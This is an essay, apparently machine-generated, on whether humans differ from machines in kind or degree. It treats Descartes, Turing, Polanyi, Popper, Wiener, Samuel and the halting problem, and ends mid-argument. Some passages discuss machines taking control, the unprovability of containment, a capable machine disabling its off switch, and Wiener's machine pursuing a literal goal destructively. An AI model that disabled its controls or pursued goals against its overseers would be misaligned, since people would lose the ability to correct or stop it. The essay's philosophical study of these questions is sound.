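# Do humans surpass machines in kind or only in degree, and what does the answer mean for keeping control of them?

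## The two answers and the terms they use

Whether humans surpass machines in kind or only in degree is an old philosophical question. It has also been a practical one since computers arrived, because people want to stay in charge of the machines they build. Their position looks secure if it comes from an ability that no machine can ever have, but a better machine could change that if people only have more of an ability that machines share.

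Those who see a difference in kind often argue that people and machines both obey the laws of physics, but that only people can also study these laws and put them to use. Those who see a difference in degree reply that machines can find and use laws too, though not yet as well as people, and that people can lose their lead.

An example from *Do Robots powered by a Quantum Processor have the Freedom to swerve?* (Neven, Read and Rees, 2021) illustrates the disagreement. Engineers design a new jet engine and calculate that it will bring a plane to 1,000 km/h, which anyone can test by timing the plane between two markers. The plane's autopilot uses sensor signals to compute the thrust and the rudder and flap angles that will keep the flight stable. The paper uses the example to show that nobody can measure how conscious an autopilot is in the way one can measure a speed, but the example also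 raises the question of understanding. An engineer and the autopilot are both physical things subject to the same aerodynamics, and both work with formulas that link flap angles to lift. Yet most people would say that only the engineer understands flight. She can work out how the wing would behave in the thin air of Mars because she knows why wings lift at all, while the autopilot would go on applying the numbers its designers chose for Earth.

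### Kind and degree

Two things differ in degree when both have an ability and one has more of it. They differ in kind when one has an ability that the other lacks and could not gain by having more of what it already has.

A difference of degree can look like a difference in kind when it crosses a threshold. Ignoring air resistance, a projectile that leaves the ground at 11.0 kilometres a second falls back to Earth, while one that leaves at 11.3 never returns. Only a little extra speed separates a projectile that can leave the Earth from one that cannot. Differences of degree can also look like differences in kind when the intermediate cases are missing. Someone who had seen only a pond and the Pacific might well take them for different kinds of thing until they saw lakes and inland seas.

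The American philosopher Mortimer Adler (1966), in *The difference it makes, part 1*, held that humans differ in kind from everything else on earth because only they have propositional speech, the ability to make statements. He then asked whether this difference is radical or superficial. A superficial difference in kind rests on an underlying difference in degree, such as a brain that has grown past some critical size. A radical difference requires something the other side lacks entirely, which for Adler meant something immaterial in the mind. His proposed test was a machine that can hold a conversation. Adler thought, in *The difference it makes, part 2*, that if engineers built one, the human difference would turn out to be superficial, and people who had accepted naturalism on faith could then hold it as knowledge. On the definitions above, Adler's superficial difference in kind counts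 as a difference in degree, because the lesser party could overcome it by gaining more of what it already has.

### Understanding, intelligence and control

The word "surpass" hides a further ambiguity, because people might be ahead of machines in one respect and behind them in another.

Understanding means having an explanation of why something happens and being able to apply it to new cases. Correct prediction is not enough. Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses from records of the intervals between earlier ones, without knowing what an eclipse is.

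Intelligence means the ability to reach goals across many kinds of task. It can be measured by setting tasks and counting successes, but the score doesn't show whether there is any understanding behind it. Definitions from computer science tend to be based on performance in this way. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, for example, the physicist Matthew Fox (2024) counts a machine as intelligent if it matches people in many or all of their intellectual activities, and his definition doesn't mention explanations.

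Control means the ability to bring a system to the states one wants, and to stop or correct it when it departs from them. A thermostat controls the temperature of a room without understanding anything, while a meteorologist may understand a hurricane very well and have no control over it. A grandmaster who loses every game to a chess program can still turn the program off.

A proof that only people understand would not prove that people will stay in control. That conclusion also requires the premise that control depends on understanding, and a thermostat, which controls temperature without understanding it, is a reason to doubt that premise in its simple form. Likewise, a machine could outdo people at every intellectual task and still have a working off switch, though it might be good at finding ways to disable it.

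### Descartes's universal instrument

The best-known early statement of the claim that people differ from machines in kind is in *Discourse on the method* (1637), by the French philosopher René Descartes. He treated the bodies of animals and people as machines made by God, much better arranged than anything people can make but running on the same mechanical principles as a clock. He thought that no one could tell a well-made mechanical ape from a real one, but that people would be able to tell a mechanical human being from a real one.

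Descartes thought a machine would give itself away first in conversation. He granted that it could utter words, and even cry out in pain when someone touched it in a particular place, but he denied that it could arrange words in varied ways to answer whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can. It would also give itself away in action. It might do many things as well as people or better, but it would fail at others, and those failures would show that it acted from the disposition of its parts and not from knowledge.

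Descartes bases both tests on one argument. Reason is a "universal instrument" that serves on every occasion, while a machine's organs need a particular arrangement for each action. He considers it "morally impossible", meaning impossible for all practical purposes, for a machine to contain enough arrangements for every situation in life. Therefore no machine can act in all of them as reason enables people to act.

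Descartes held explicitly that people differ from animals in kind and that animals have no reason at all. He argued that speech takes very little reason and that individuals within a species vary, so if apes had the same kind of reason as people but less of it, the best of them should speak at least as well as the slowest child, and they do not. This inference is weak because the ranges of reason in apes and people could lie far apart on one scale without overlapping, and apes may have less than the little that speech takes.

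His more interesting argument concerns the clock, which measures time more exactly than people can. He argued that this kind of excellence is no sign of a mind. If it were, animals that beat us at one task would have more reason than we do and would beat us at everything, but they do badly at other tasks. People still reason like this when they cite a program's strange mistakes as proof that there is no mind behind its successes. The argument depends on the assumption that a mind that is good at one task must be good at all of them, which is not true of people either.

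The main argument, however, depends on the premise about organs. That premise fairly described seventeenth-century automata, but it does not apply to the machine Alan Turing described three centuries later.

### The universal computer

Turing, an English mathematician, wanted to define precisely what a human clerk can work out by following fixed rules with pencil and paper. His 1936 paper describes simple abstract machines, each with one job, and these fit Descartes's picture well enough. It then describes a machine that can do the job of any of them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) explains, this universal machine has two parts: a memory, which holds both instructions and data, and a control mechanism, which reads the instructions and carries them out. To make it behave like another machine, one writes a description of that machine into the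 memory, which changes the instructions but not the parts.

A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Nielsen (2015), in *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing*, compares this to a car that can also serve as a bicycle, an aeroplane, a submarine and a spaceship. Almost every modern computer is universal, which is why one laptop can run both a flight simulator and a spreadsheet.

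Universality is also a clear example of a threshold. In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985), the physicist David Deutsch observed that computer designers soon reach a point where adding hardware doesn't let the machine compute any more functions, provided it never runs out of memory. Beyond that point, machines differ in speed and storage, which are matters of degree. People are past this threshold too. Turing remarked in 1948 that a man with paper, pencil and an eraser, under strict discipline, is in effect a universal machine.

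A program can be general, since it can learn or write other programs. This weakens a reply that a follower of Descartes could make, that programs have taken the place of organs and a computer still needs a separate one for each thing it does. It is still an open question whether any program could serve on every occasion, as reason does. Turing's machine removes Descartes's ground for denying that such a program is possible, but doesn't give a reason to believe that it is.

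The physical Church–Turing thesis may supply one. It is named after a weaker thesis that Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church put forward independently in the 1930s, which says that a Turing machine can do whatever a person can do by rote, without insight or ingenuity. That original thesis has no bearing on what brains can do when they are not working by rote. The physical thesis makes the much stronger claim that a universal computer can compute whatever a physical system can. In 1985 Deutsch proposed a still stronger version, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system, where "perfectly" means that no experiment on inputs and outputs could tell the two apart. Deutsch pointed out that Turing's machine cannot meet this standard in classical physics, because classical quantities vary continuously and the machine has only a countable number of possible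 inputs. He therefore described a universal quantum computer that could. Other versions keep Turing's machine and require only simulation to any desired accuracy.

Applied to people, the thesis gives a short argument:

1. A human brain is a finite physical system.
2. A universal computer can simulate any finite physical system as closely as one likes.
3. So there is some program that would make a universal computer respond as a brain responds.
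4. So whatever people achieve by answering, planning and theorising, a computer with that program could achieve.

If this is right, a computer can fall short of a person only because it lacks the right program, speed or memory, and none of these is a permanent barrier. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, Deutsch concludes that artificial general intelligence (AGI, for him a machine that can explain anything that can be explained) must be possible. He also maintains there that the field had made no progress towards it in six decades. The two claims are compatible because, if computers lack the right program, more speed and memory will not provide it. People could therefore differ in kind from all existing machines, even though the difference need not last.

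The argument relies on the physical Church–Turing thesis, a claim about nature that nobody has proved. Nielsen noted in 2015 that no one had derived it from the laws of physics, partly because physicists have no complete theory of quantum gravity. The Stanford Encyclopedia also treats its truth as an open question. In 1981 the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that a system obeying the ordinary wave equation can start in a computable state and then behave in ways no Turing machine can simulate, though nobody knows whether such a starting state is physically possible. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini (2011), in *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*, defends only a modest form of the thesis, which covers what physical systems compute and not everything they do. With this form, step 2 of the argument needs the extra premise that a brain is computing when it understands something,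 which some philosophers reject.

A believer in a permanent difference in kind can thus defend it in several ways, but each has a problem. Descartes held that the rational soul cannot arise from matter and that God must create it expressly. Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia, whose objection Fox recalls, asked him how something without any physical properties could move a body. A believer could instead say that the brain exploits physics beyond the reach of any computer. But then engineers might build a device that exploits the same physics, and the difference would separate people from computers, not from machines in general. A believer could also accept that a computer could behave exactly like a person but deny that it would understand anything. This may be correct, but it does little to ease worries about control, since a machine that plans and acts as people do has the same effects whether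 it understands or not.

### Four positions on control

Neither answer, kind or degree, is enough by itself to establish whether people will stay in charge, because understanding and control are separate. Each answer has two versions.

| Position | Main reason |
|---|---|
| Different in kind, so control is safe | A machine has no aims of its own and only carries out those of people |
| Different in kind until a machine becomes a person, after which control is wrong | A machine that can create explanations is a person, and people must not own persons |
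| Different in degree, so control will be lost | Machines will overtake people, and the more capable party ends up in charge |
| Different in degree, but control can be kept | People can design and limit machines that outperform them |

Arthur Samuel, who wrote an early program that learned to play draughts, held that control is safe because a machine has no will of its own. Deutsch treats control as a moral question rather than a practical one. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Knowledge creation and its risks*, he argued in a Cambridge talk that AGIs are people and that trying to shackle their thinking is slavery. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) therefore wants an AGI to be free to form its own conjectures. The introduction to his essay notes that several other contributors to the volume would consider this proposal dangerous.

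Turing warned in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues argued more formally that nobody can guarantee control over intelligent machines in general. They reason that a method for doing so would also solve the halting problem, the task of deciding for every possible program whether it will ever stop, which Turing machines provably cannot do. Fox, who examines their argument, disagrees in part. He finds that the theorem behind such results does not cover every trait one might want a machine to have, so it is not necessarily impossible to decide, for example, whether an arbitrary machine is contained. He adds that a proof may well be possible for particular designs and particular requirements, such as a working off switch. The dispute is about what anyone can prove for all machines at once, and it does not depend on the size of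 the gap in intelligence between humans and machines.

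## What it means to obey a physical law, and what it means to use one

The simplest case for a difference in kind between people and machines is the argument from physical law:

1. Machines obey the laws of physics and do nothing else with them.
2. People obey these laws too, but they also study and manipulate them.
3. Anything that merely obeys laws lacks the ability to study and manipulate them altogether.
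4. So people differ from machines in kind.

Step 3 is close to a truism, so the argument depends on the first two steps. The argument also needs the unstated premise that machines could not gain the ability just by becoming more powerful, and no survey of what machines do today could establish that. An earlier problem is that "manipulate" and "obey" both mean less than they seem to.

### What people do when they manipulate a law

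Nobody can change a law of physics. People choose the conditions under which it operates. Take a pendulum clock. For small swings, the time a pendulum needs to swing out and back is

T = 2π√(L/g)

where L is its length and g is the strength of gravity. The clockmaker has no say over the equation, and none over g unless she moves the clock, but she can choose L. If she wants a swing of two seconds she makes the pendulum about 99.4 centimetres long, and gravity does the rest. On the Moon the same pendulum would take 4.9 seconds, and she would have to shorten it to about 16 centimetres.

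The English philosopher Francis Bacon made the general point in *First Book of Aphorisms* (1620): "Nature to be commanded must be obeyed". In the next aphorism he added that people can only put natural bodies together or pull them apart, and that nature, working within, does the rest. On this view, the clockmaker only fixes a weight at a certain distance along a rod. Step 2 then means only that people arrange things so that the laws give the results they want, which a beaver also does when it dams a stream.

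People can use a law without knowing it. They brewed beer for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast is alive. Bacon also wrote that people cannot produce an effect when they don't know its cause. If that were true, anything that used a law would have to know it, which would rule out most machines. But a few aphorisms later, he remarked that the useful works of his time came more from chance and experiment than from science. Knowledge matters most in new cases. For example, a clockmaker who knows the pendulum equation can cut a pendulum for the Moon without going there to test rods.

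The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* sets out a more exact account of manipulation by the philosopher James Woodward. It starts from the idea that one thing causes another if changing the first in the right way would change the second. A falling barometer needle is a good sign of a storm, but pushing the needle back up would not prevent the storm, because air pressure causes both. Some regularities therefore let us predict an event but not control it.

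Woodward calls a change of the right sort an intervention. In a drug trial, the experimenter's decision about who takes the drug is an intervention if it meets four conditions:

- The decision alone settles who takes the drug.
- It affects recovery only through the drug, and not, for example, by giving patients hope.
- Nothing that influences the decision also affects recovery by another route, as would happen if doctors picked the healthiest patients.
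- It leaves the other causes of recovery as they were.

None of these conditions mentions a person. The decision can be made by tossing a coin, and even a process with no living thing in it can qualify, which scientists call a natural experiment. An earlier theory, published by Peter Menzies and Huw Price in 1993, did give agents a special role. It held that A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. That might have supported the argument from physical law, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that freedom is the wrong requirement. An experimenter could watch the air pressure and freely choose to set the barometer needle to match it. The needle's position would still correlate with storms without causing them.

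### What it means to obey one

The word "obey" comes from human law, where it implies a choice, since a driver who obeys the speed limit could break it. If the car goes over a cliff, neither it nor the driver can disobey gravity. Obeying a physical law means only that the law correctly describes what something does, and as far as anyone knows this is true of everything.

On a lecture slide titled *We're not mere machines*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad provisionally defines a machine as any system that operates according to the causal laws of physics, and then asks what we are. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, wrote in *Minds and Machines*, a page of his book *The Society of Mind*, that he saw no reason to doubt that brains are machines with enormous numbers of parts, all of which follow physical laws.

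While an engineer works out the lift of a wing, the ions crossing the membranes of her nerve cells obey the same electrical laws as the electrons in an autopilot. If obeying physical laws ruled out using them, she couldn't use them either. The argument therefore depends on the claim that machines "merely" obey these laws and do nothing else, which is the conclusion it was supposed to prove.

This proves only that people and machines both obey physical law, not that they are alike in other ways. *Ain’t Nobody Here But Us Machines*, a textbook chapter that describes its author as a biological robot, grants that getting from "we're molecular machines" to "we could run on an ordinary computer" takes "another leap of faith". The physical Church–Turing thesis is an attempt to justify that leap, which can't be justified just by pointing out that people and machines obey the same physics.

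### The thermostat

An old-fashioned thermostat contains a strip of brass bonded to a strip of steel. Brass expands more than steel when it warms, so the double strip bends as the temperature changes. Suppose that at 19.5°C it touches a contact and completes a circuit, which starts the boiler, and that at 20.5°C it bends away again and the boiler stops. A simple equation describes the room:

dT/dt = −k(T − T₀) + hu

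Here T is the temperature inside and T₀ the temperature outside, k measures how quickly the house leaks heat, h is the rate at which the boiler warms it, and u is 1 when the boiler is on and 0 when it is off. Suppose k is 0.1 per hour and h is 3 degrees per hour. When it is 20°C inside and 5°C outside, the house loses 1.5 degrees an hour, so the boiler has to run half the time to keep it at 20°C. When it is 0°C outside, the boiler has to run two-thirds of the time, and at −10°C it has to run all the time. On any colder night, the thermostat can't keep the house at 20°C.

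Every part of this process is ordinary physics, yet the thermostat controls the room's temperature. So step 1 is false even for a simple machine.

A defender of the argument can reply that the thermostat doesn't use the laws of heat, and that its designer uses them through the thermostat. This reply has some merit. Suppose an electrician wires the thermostat to an air conditioner by mistake. On a cool evening the strip touches the contact and the air conditioner starts. The room gets colder, so the contact stays closed and the air conditioner keeps cooling the house as far as it can. A person would notice within minutes, but nothing inside the thermostat represents what its switch does to the room.

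The thermostat's normal switching is not an intervention under Woodward's conditions, because the cold weather that triggers it also affects the room directly, through the walls. In a well-regulated house, the boiler runs most on the coldest days while the indoor temperature hardly moves, so someone who had only the records might conclude that boilers don't heat houses. To discover the boiler's effect, a controller would have to switch it at random for a while and compare the results. A short program could do this, and could reverse its own rule if it found that switching the boiler on made the room colder.

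That program would have studied a causal relationship and used it. It would have learned only one fact about one house, far less than aerodynamics, and its programmer would have chosen what to vary and measure. But the example still makes the claim that people study and manipulate laws while machines don't hard to defend as it stands. If the engineer has something no machine could have, it must lie in what she knows or how she came to know it.

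### Design as something physics leaves open

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, gives the argument better support in *Life's Irreducible Structure* (1968). He thought that "it's all just physics" is false even of a sewing machine.

The equation for the room shows his reason. The laws of heat flow determine how the temperature changes once u has a value, but they don't determine that u should be 1 below 19.5°C and 0 above 20.5°C. That depends on where somebody put the contact. Polanyi borrows the physicist's term "boundary conditions" for such facts. When Galileo rolled balls down a slope, the laws of mechanics governed the rolling, but Galileo chose the angle of the slope. A machine is therefore under what Polanyi calls dual control. Physics and chemistry govern its materials, and its design governs what the materials do together. If the machine breaks, its materials still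 obey the same laws, but the design no longer governs what they do together.

He extends this to living things. Organs have functions, as machine parts do, and an organism's structure harnesses chemistry to perform them. The structure comes from DNA, which can carry information only because chemical forces do not dictate the order of its bases. If they did, DNA would be like a crystal, which is highly ordered but carries almost no information. Similarly, the chemistry of ink doesn't determine the text on a page.

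Polanyi's argument improves on the original because it explains clearly how something can obey physics completely while physics leaves out the most important fact about it. But it doesn't separate people from machines. Polanyi explicitly groups machines with living things, apart from inanimate nature, so a thermostat belongs with the engineer rather than with a rock.

Even that distinction is less sharp than Polanyi wanted. A riverbed guides water much as a mill channel does. He would answer that we care about the mill channel for what it makes the water do, whereas natural boundaries don't harness anything for a purpose. But he also grants that a shift of attention can sometimes turn one kind of boundary into the other. And he allows a higher level's control to shrink gradually to nothing, so that the higher levels of life may be present "in traces" long before they become prominent, as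 one would expect of a difference in degree.

Polanyi makes a stronger claim about the mind. He thinks that consciousness goes beyond mechanism as well as physics, and that no mechanical device can possess it. His main argument concerns a person looking at a cat. A neurophysiologist who examines that person's brain finds nerve signals and no cat, much as someone who can't read a language sees letters and no meaning. The person looks *from* the signals *to* the cat, while the scientist looks *at* the signals. Polanyi concludes that the mind relies on its mechanisms but is not determined by them.

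The observation is good, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because machines also have features that disappear when one looks only at their parts. A technician who probes the circuits of a chess computer can measure voltages but won't see a threat to the queen. Polanyi himself had already said that a list of a machine's physical details doesn't reveal that it is a machine. He could insist that only the person has a view from the inside, and he may be right, but that is a separate claim about consciousness that boundary conditions don't support.

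Polanyi begins by remarking that if people died out, the laws of nature would continue but the production of machines would stop, since only people can construct them. But an engineer didn't choose the structure of her own brain. On Polanyi's account, DNA supplied it, and variation and selection supplied the DNA, so her design came from outside her, as the thermostat's did. This weakens the argument, which a defender might make, that people are special because they set the boundaries of machines while nobody sets theirs.

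### How a plan can move matter

The philosopher Karl Popper considered the same problem in human decisions. In his 1965 lecture *Of Clouds and Clocks*, quoted on the website Information Philosopher, clouds stand for systems governed by chance and clocks for perfectly predictable ones. If people are clocks, physics has already fixed what they will do, so their reasoning seems to make no difference. Many philosophers had thought that the only alternative to determinism was pure chance.

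The physicist Arthur Compton designed a model of chance at work, though he didn't much like it. In the model, a device amplifies a single quantum jump, which either sets off an explosion or destroys the relay that would have triggered it, so one unpredictable event in an atom has the effect of a momentous decision. Popper objected that this is like tossing a penny because you can't make up your mind, which is nothing like making a rational decision, and he noted that computers can have penny-tossing devices built in. He argued that rational behaviour must be something between perfect chance and perfect determinism. If Popper is right, quantum randomness by itself can't be what sets people apart from machines, since engineers can add it to a machine without making the machine more rational.

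Popper explained his alternative more clearly in a later lecture, *Three Worlds* (1978), which divided reality into physical things, mental experiences and the products of the human mind, such as theories, symphonies and constitutions. He counted as real whatever can have a causal effect on physical things, directly or indirectly. Theories pass this test, he argued, because people have changed the physical world far more with science than with screwdrivers or scissors. A theory has its effect indirectly, by influencing what someone thinks, which influences their brain, which then moves their body.

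Popper was right that content matters, but it matters in machines too. If a pilot changes the destination in an autopilot's flight plan, the plane flies somewhere else, and two autopilots with quite different circuits will fly to the same place if they hold the same plan. In this sense, something abstract steers the plane without anyone thinking about it at the time. Popper could reply that a human mind wrote the plan, which is usually true of flight plans. But he defines his third world as the products of the human mind, so it would exclude a theory that a machine came up with by itself, however well the theory worked. His definition cannot settle whether a machine could produce such a theory, because that is a question of fact.

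### Choosing a level of description

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three "stances" for predicting what something will do. In the physical stance, one works from the thing's material make-up and the laws of physics. In the design stance, one assumes that it will work as designed, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without opening it. In the intentional stance, one treats it as an agent with beliefs and goals, and expects it to do whatever makes sense given those. Someone playing against a chess program takes the intentional stance, because calculating the computer's voltages would be impractical and predicting the program's moves from its goals works fairly well.

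All three are available for the autopilot and for the engineer.

| Stance | Autopilot | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Currents flow through its circuits | Ions cross the membranes of her nerve cells |
| Design | It compares the plane's heading with the set heading and moves the rudder | Her visual system detects edges and her memory retrieves formulas |
| Intentional | It is trying to hold the course | She wants the wing to give more lift |

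The argument from physical law uses the top row's terms for the autopilot and the bottom row's terms for the engineer, so they look like different kinds of thing. When both are described in terms from the same row, the contrast between obeying physics and using it disappears.

Dennett imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict everything people do without thinking of them as having beliefs. They could foresee each movement of a stockbroker's fingers as she placed an order for shares. But they would miss that she could have placed the same order by phone or by letter, with different movements and the same effect on the market. The Martians would be as justified in saying that people only obey physics as people are in saying it of autopilots. They would be right that people obey physics, but wrong that this is all people do.

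None of this shows that the autopilot really has a goal. Many philosophers hold that the engineer literally has beliefs and goals, while describing the autopilot that way is merely convenient, and they may be correct. But to show this, they need an account of what beliefs and goals are. Saying that the autopilot only obeys physics doesn't provide one, because that is equally true of the engineer.

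Minsky went further and thought that the choice between a difference of degree and a sharp boundary is partly a choice of words. We can say that people have well-developed minds and stones have almost none, or that only people and perhaps some animals have minds at all. He saw no fact that could settle the matter until there are better ways to classify processes. This is plausible for the word "mind" but much less so for abilities, because whether a machine can work out a law that nobody has told it, and then build something with it, is not a question about vocabulary.

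### The premise the argument needs

Anyone who argues from physical law that humans differ in kind from machines has to name something people do with laws that no machine could do. There are two serious candidates.

One candidate for a difference in kind is that human minds do something no computer can, as the mathematician Roger Penrose believes. The other is that only people create explanations. The most developed version of this idea is Deutsch's view that people are universal explainers, able to explain anything that can be explained.

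With either premise in place, the argument becomes:

1. People and machines both obey the laws of physics.
2. People create explanations of how the world works, and use them to design things that nobody has tried.
3. No machine can do this, however much speed, memory or data it has.
4. So people differ from machines in kind.

This version is valid, but step 3 alone now supports the conclusion, so step 1 could be deleted. The two ways of supporting step 3 require different evidence. Showing a limit on all computers would require a proof, or a physical process in the brain that no computer can simulate, and the limit would hold for every future program. The claim that only people create explanations is easier to refute, because a single machine that created one would be enough. That claim could also be true today and become false later, as Deutsch's own view allows.

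## Does a machine that obeys its program obey its makers?

People write the programs that computers run, and many have found this reassuring. Their reasoning goes like this:

1. A computer does only what its program specifies.
2. People write the program.
3. So a computer does only what people have decided it should do.
4. So people stay in control of it.

The English mathematician Ada Lovelace gave an early version of step 3 in 1843. She wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, could originate nothing and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She wanted to warn readers against exaggerating the engine's powers, but later writers took the same idea as a reason to feel safe.

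Turing answered her in 1950. If she meant that machines never do anything new, he asked how anyone could be sure that their own original work had not simply grown from what they were taught. If she meant that machines never surprise us, he replied that they often surprised him, because he hadn't done enough calculation to know what to expect. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses this explanation as its epigraph. Turing thought that philosophers and mathematicians were prone to the mistake of assuming that anyone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. A person can know every line of a program without knowing what it will do, so step 3 does not follow from steps 1 and 2.

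### Wiener's warning

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in the journal *Science*, Wiener (1960) argued that the public should reject both the idea that a machine can produce only what people put into it and the conclusion that people can always step in and change what it is doing.

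His main example was a program that plays draughts. The simplest kind gives each possible move a score:

score = w₁ × (pieces gained) + w₂ × (mobility) + w₃ × (command of the board) + …

The programmer chooses the weights used to score possible moves, and the program makes the move with the highest score. A learning program also stops playing from time to time, searches the record of past games for the weights that would have best fitted the games won, and then continues with those weights. According to Wiener, such a program could clearly beat the person who wrote it after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He concluded that it had escaped its maker's fully effective control.

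That conclusion is too strong, because he can still switch the program off, as can a grandmaster who loses to one at chess. Wiener's better argument is about time. He granted that people can probably understand any machine they build eventually. But a machine may finish its task long before they do, and then their criticism is useless, just as good brakes don't help a driver who sees the wall too late.

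Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, an illness in which the muscles work but no longer send back information about where the limbs are, so the patient falls over. In the same way, an off switch is useless to someone who doesn't know when to press it. Fox mentions the trading firm Knight Capital, whose rogue trading program lost $460 million in forty-five minutes without having to outwit anyone.

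Wiener added that machines carry out instructions literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner is bankrupted by unsold bottles before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also imagined a machine trained on war games to run a nuclear war. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and destroy the country. So if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they need to be sure the purpose they gave it is the one they really want.

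The argument has limits. The factory owner could have counted his bottles, and a fast machine can have a fast safeguard, just as a house has a fuse that cuts the current before anyone smells smoke. But somebody has to foresee the danger to design the safeguard.

Wiener also claimed, less convincingly, that complete intelligence and complete subservience don't go together. He compared machines to slaves, whom masters want to be both intelligent and subservient, and thought that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their duller Roman masters. But a Greek slave had aims of his own before anyone enslaved him, and Wiener gave no reason why a machine should acquire aims just by becoming more intelligent.

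### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, who wrote the best-known learning program for draughts, answered Wiener in *Science* that September. In passages reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that it derives from them using the programmer's rules.

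"Put in" can mean that everything the machine does follows from its program and data, which is true and which Wiener never denied. It can also mean that somebody knew or intended everything the machine does, which is false even of Samuel's own program. Samuel supplied the rules of draughts and a method for adjusting the weights, but not the weights that beat him. If he had known those, he could have used them himself. Similarly, Pythagoras's theorem follows from Euclid's axioms, but someone can copy out the axioms without learning the theorem.

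Samuel had a deeper reason for his view. He wrote that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic, or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. His argument was in effect:

1. If a machine could have intentions of its own, then either magic exists or people are mechanical too and their will is an illusion.
2. There is no magic.
3. Human will is not an illusion.
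4. So a machine's intentions are never its own.

This argument relies on a difference in kind between people and machines. Without one, the same reasoning would apply to people. Genes and upbringing shape every child, and if that made all her later intentions somebody else's, nobody would have any of their own. Samuel avoided this result by treating human will as non-mechanical, but he gave no argument for that in these passages. He also overlooked the possibility that people are mechanical and still have a real will. Most philosophers who think the mind is physical believe something like this. If they are right, being mechanical doesn't rule out having a will, and step 1 fails.

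Even if Samuel was right that machines have no will, he did not answer Wiener, because none of Wiener's examples requires a machine to have one. The bottle factory keeps making bottles because nobody has stopped it. A thermostat mistakenly wired to an air conditioner will chill a house all night, though it has no will.

Samuel never changed his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments he wrote for the mathematician P. R. Masani about Wiener's work, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and judged his fears largely unjustified. Yet in the same comments he estimated that computers were a million times faster than the brain, and this speed advantage was what worried Wiener.

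Samuel also complained that Wiener's followers were blaming computers for human failings. He had a point, although Wiener would have agreed with much of it. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener said the danger of computers getting the upper hand was essentially "intellectual laziness", since people didn't bother to learn what machines can and cannot do. Both men thought disasters would come from human mistakes. Samuel concluded that machines are no threat, but that doesn't follow, because people make mistakes all the time and a fast machine carries them out before anyone can correct them.

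### Fixed rules, unpredictable results

The two men also left open whether a careful programmer who understood every line of a program and had plenty of time could always work out what it would do. A very small machine shows how hard this can be.

The machine works on an endless row of squares, each holding a 0 or a 1. It looks at one square at a time and is always in one of five states, A to E. The state and the symbol on the square together determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state comes next:

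| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to C |
| B | write 1, move right, go to C | write 1, move right, stay in B |
| C | write 1, move right, go to D | write 0, move left, go to E |
| D | write 1, move left, go to A | write 1, move left, stay in D |
| E | write 1, move right, stop | write 0, move left, go to A |

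The machine starts in state A with every square holding 0, and it stops only if it meets a 0 while in state E. Anyone can learn these rules in a few minutes, but it's hard to tell from the table whether the machine will ever stop.

It does stop, after 47,176,870 steps, when it has left 4,098 ones on the row. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found it in 1989. There is a pattern in its behaviour, though it takes some work to find. After 15 steps the machine has written a block of six 1s and is back in state A, just to the left of them. From then on it keeps returning to that position with a longer block. If the block has n ones, the next one depends on the remainder when n is divided by 3:

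- With no remainder, the next block has 5n/3 + 6 ones.
- With remainder 1, it has 5(n − 1)/3 + 9 ones.
- With remainder 2, the machine makes one last pass and stops.

The blocks therefore have 6, 16, 34, 64, 114, 196, 334, 564, 946, 1,584, 2,646, 4,416, 7,366 and 12,284 ones, and 12,284 is the first of these numbers to leave remainder 2. The pattern reduces 47 million steps to a dozen or so lines of arithmetic. But even someone who knows the pattern has to work through the list to find out where it ends. The process involves no chance, so a machine can be deterministic and still very hard to predict.

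Mathematicians call this machine the five-state busy beaver because it runs the longest of all the five-state machines that ever stop. This was difficult to prove because each of the ten entries in the table can take 21 forms (two symbols, two directions and five next states, or else stopping), which gives nearly 17 trillion machines. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote in 2021, about 40 of them still seemed to run for ever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that the last of these do run for ever.

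The result gives a simple test for any five-state machine that starts on an empty row. If it hasn't stopped after 47,176,870 steps, it never will. The corresponding number for six-state machines is unknown. One that Pavel Kropitz found in 2010 runs for more than 10^36,534 steps before it stops, so nobody could ever find out that it stops just by watching it.

### The halting problem

No single method can work for every program, even with unlimited time. Such a method would solve the halting problem, and Turing proved in 1936 that no method can.

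Running the program and waiting is only half a solution. If it stops, the question is settled, but if it is still running after a year, it may stop tomorrow or never. To see why nothing better is possible in general, suppose that someone has written a perfect checker, which takes any program and any input and always answers correctly whether the program will stop. Then anyone could write another program, which we can call Contrary:

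1. Contrary takes the text of some program as its input.
2. It uses the checker to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input.
3. If the answer is yes, Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the answer is no, it stops.

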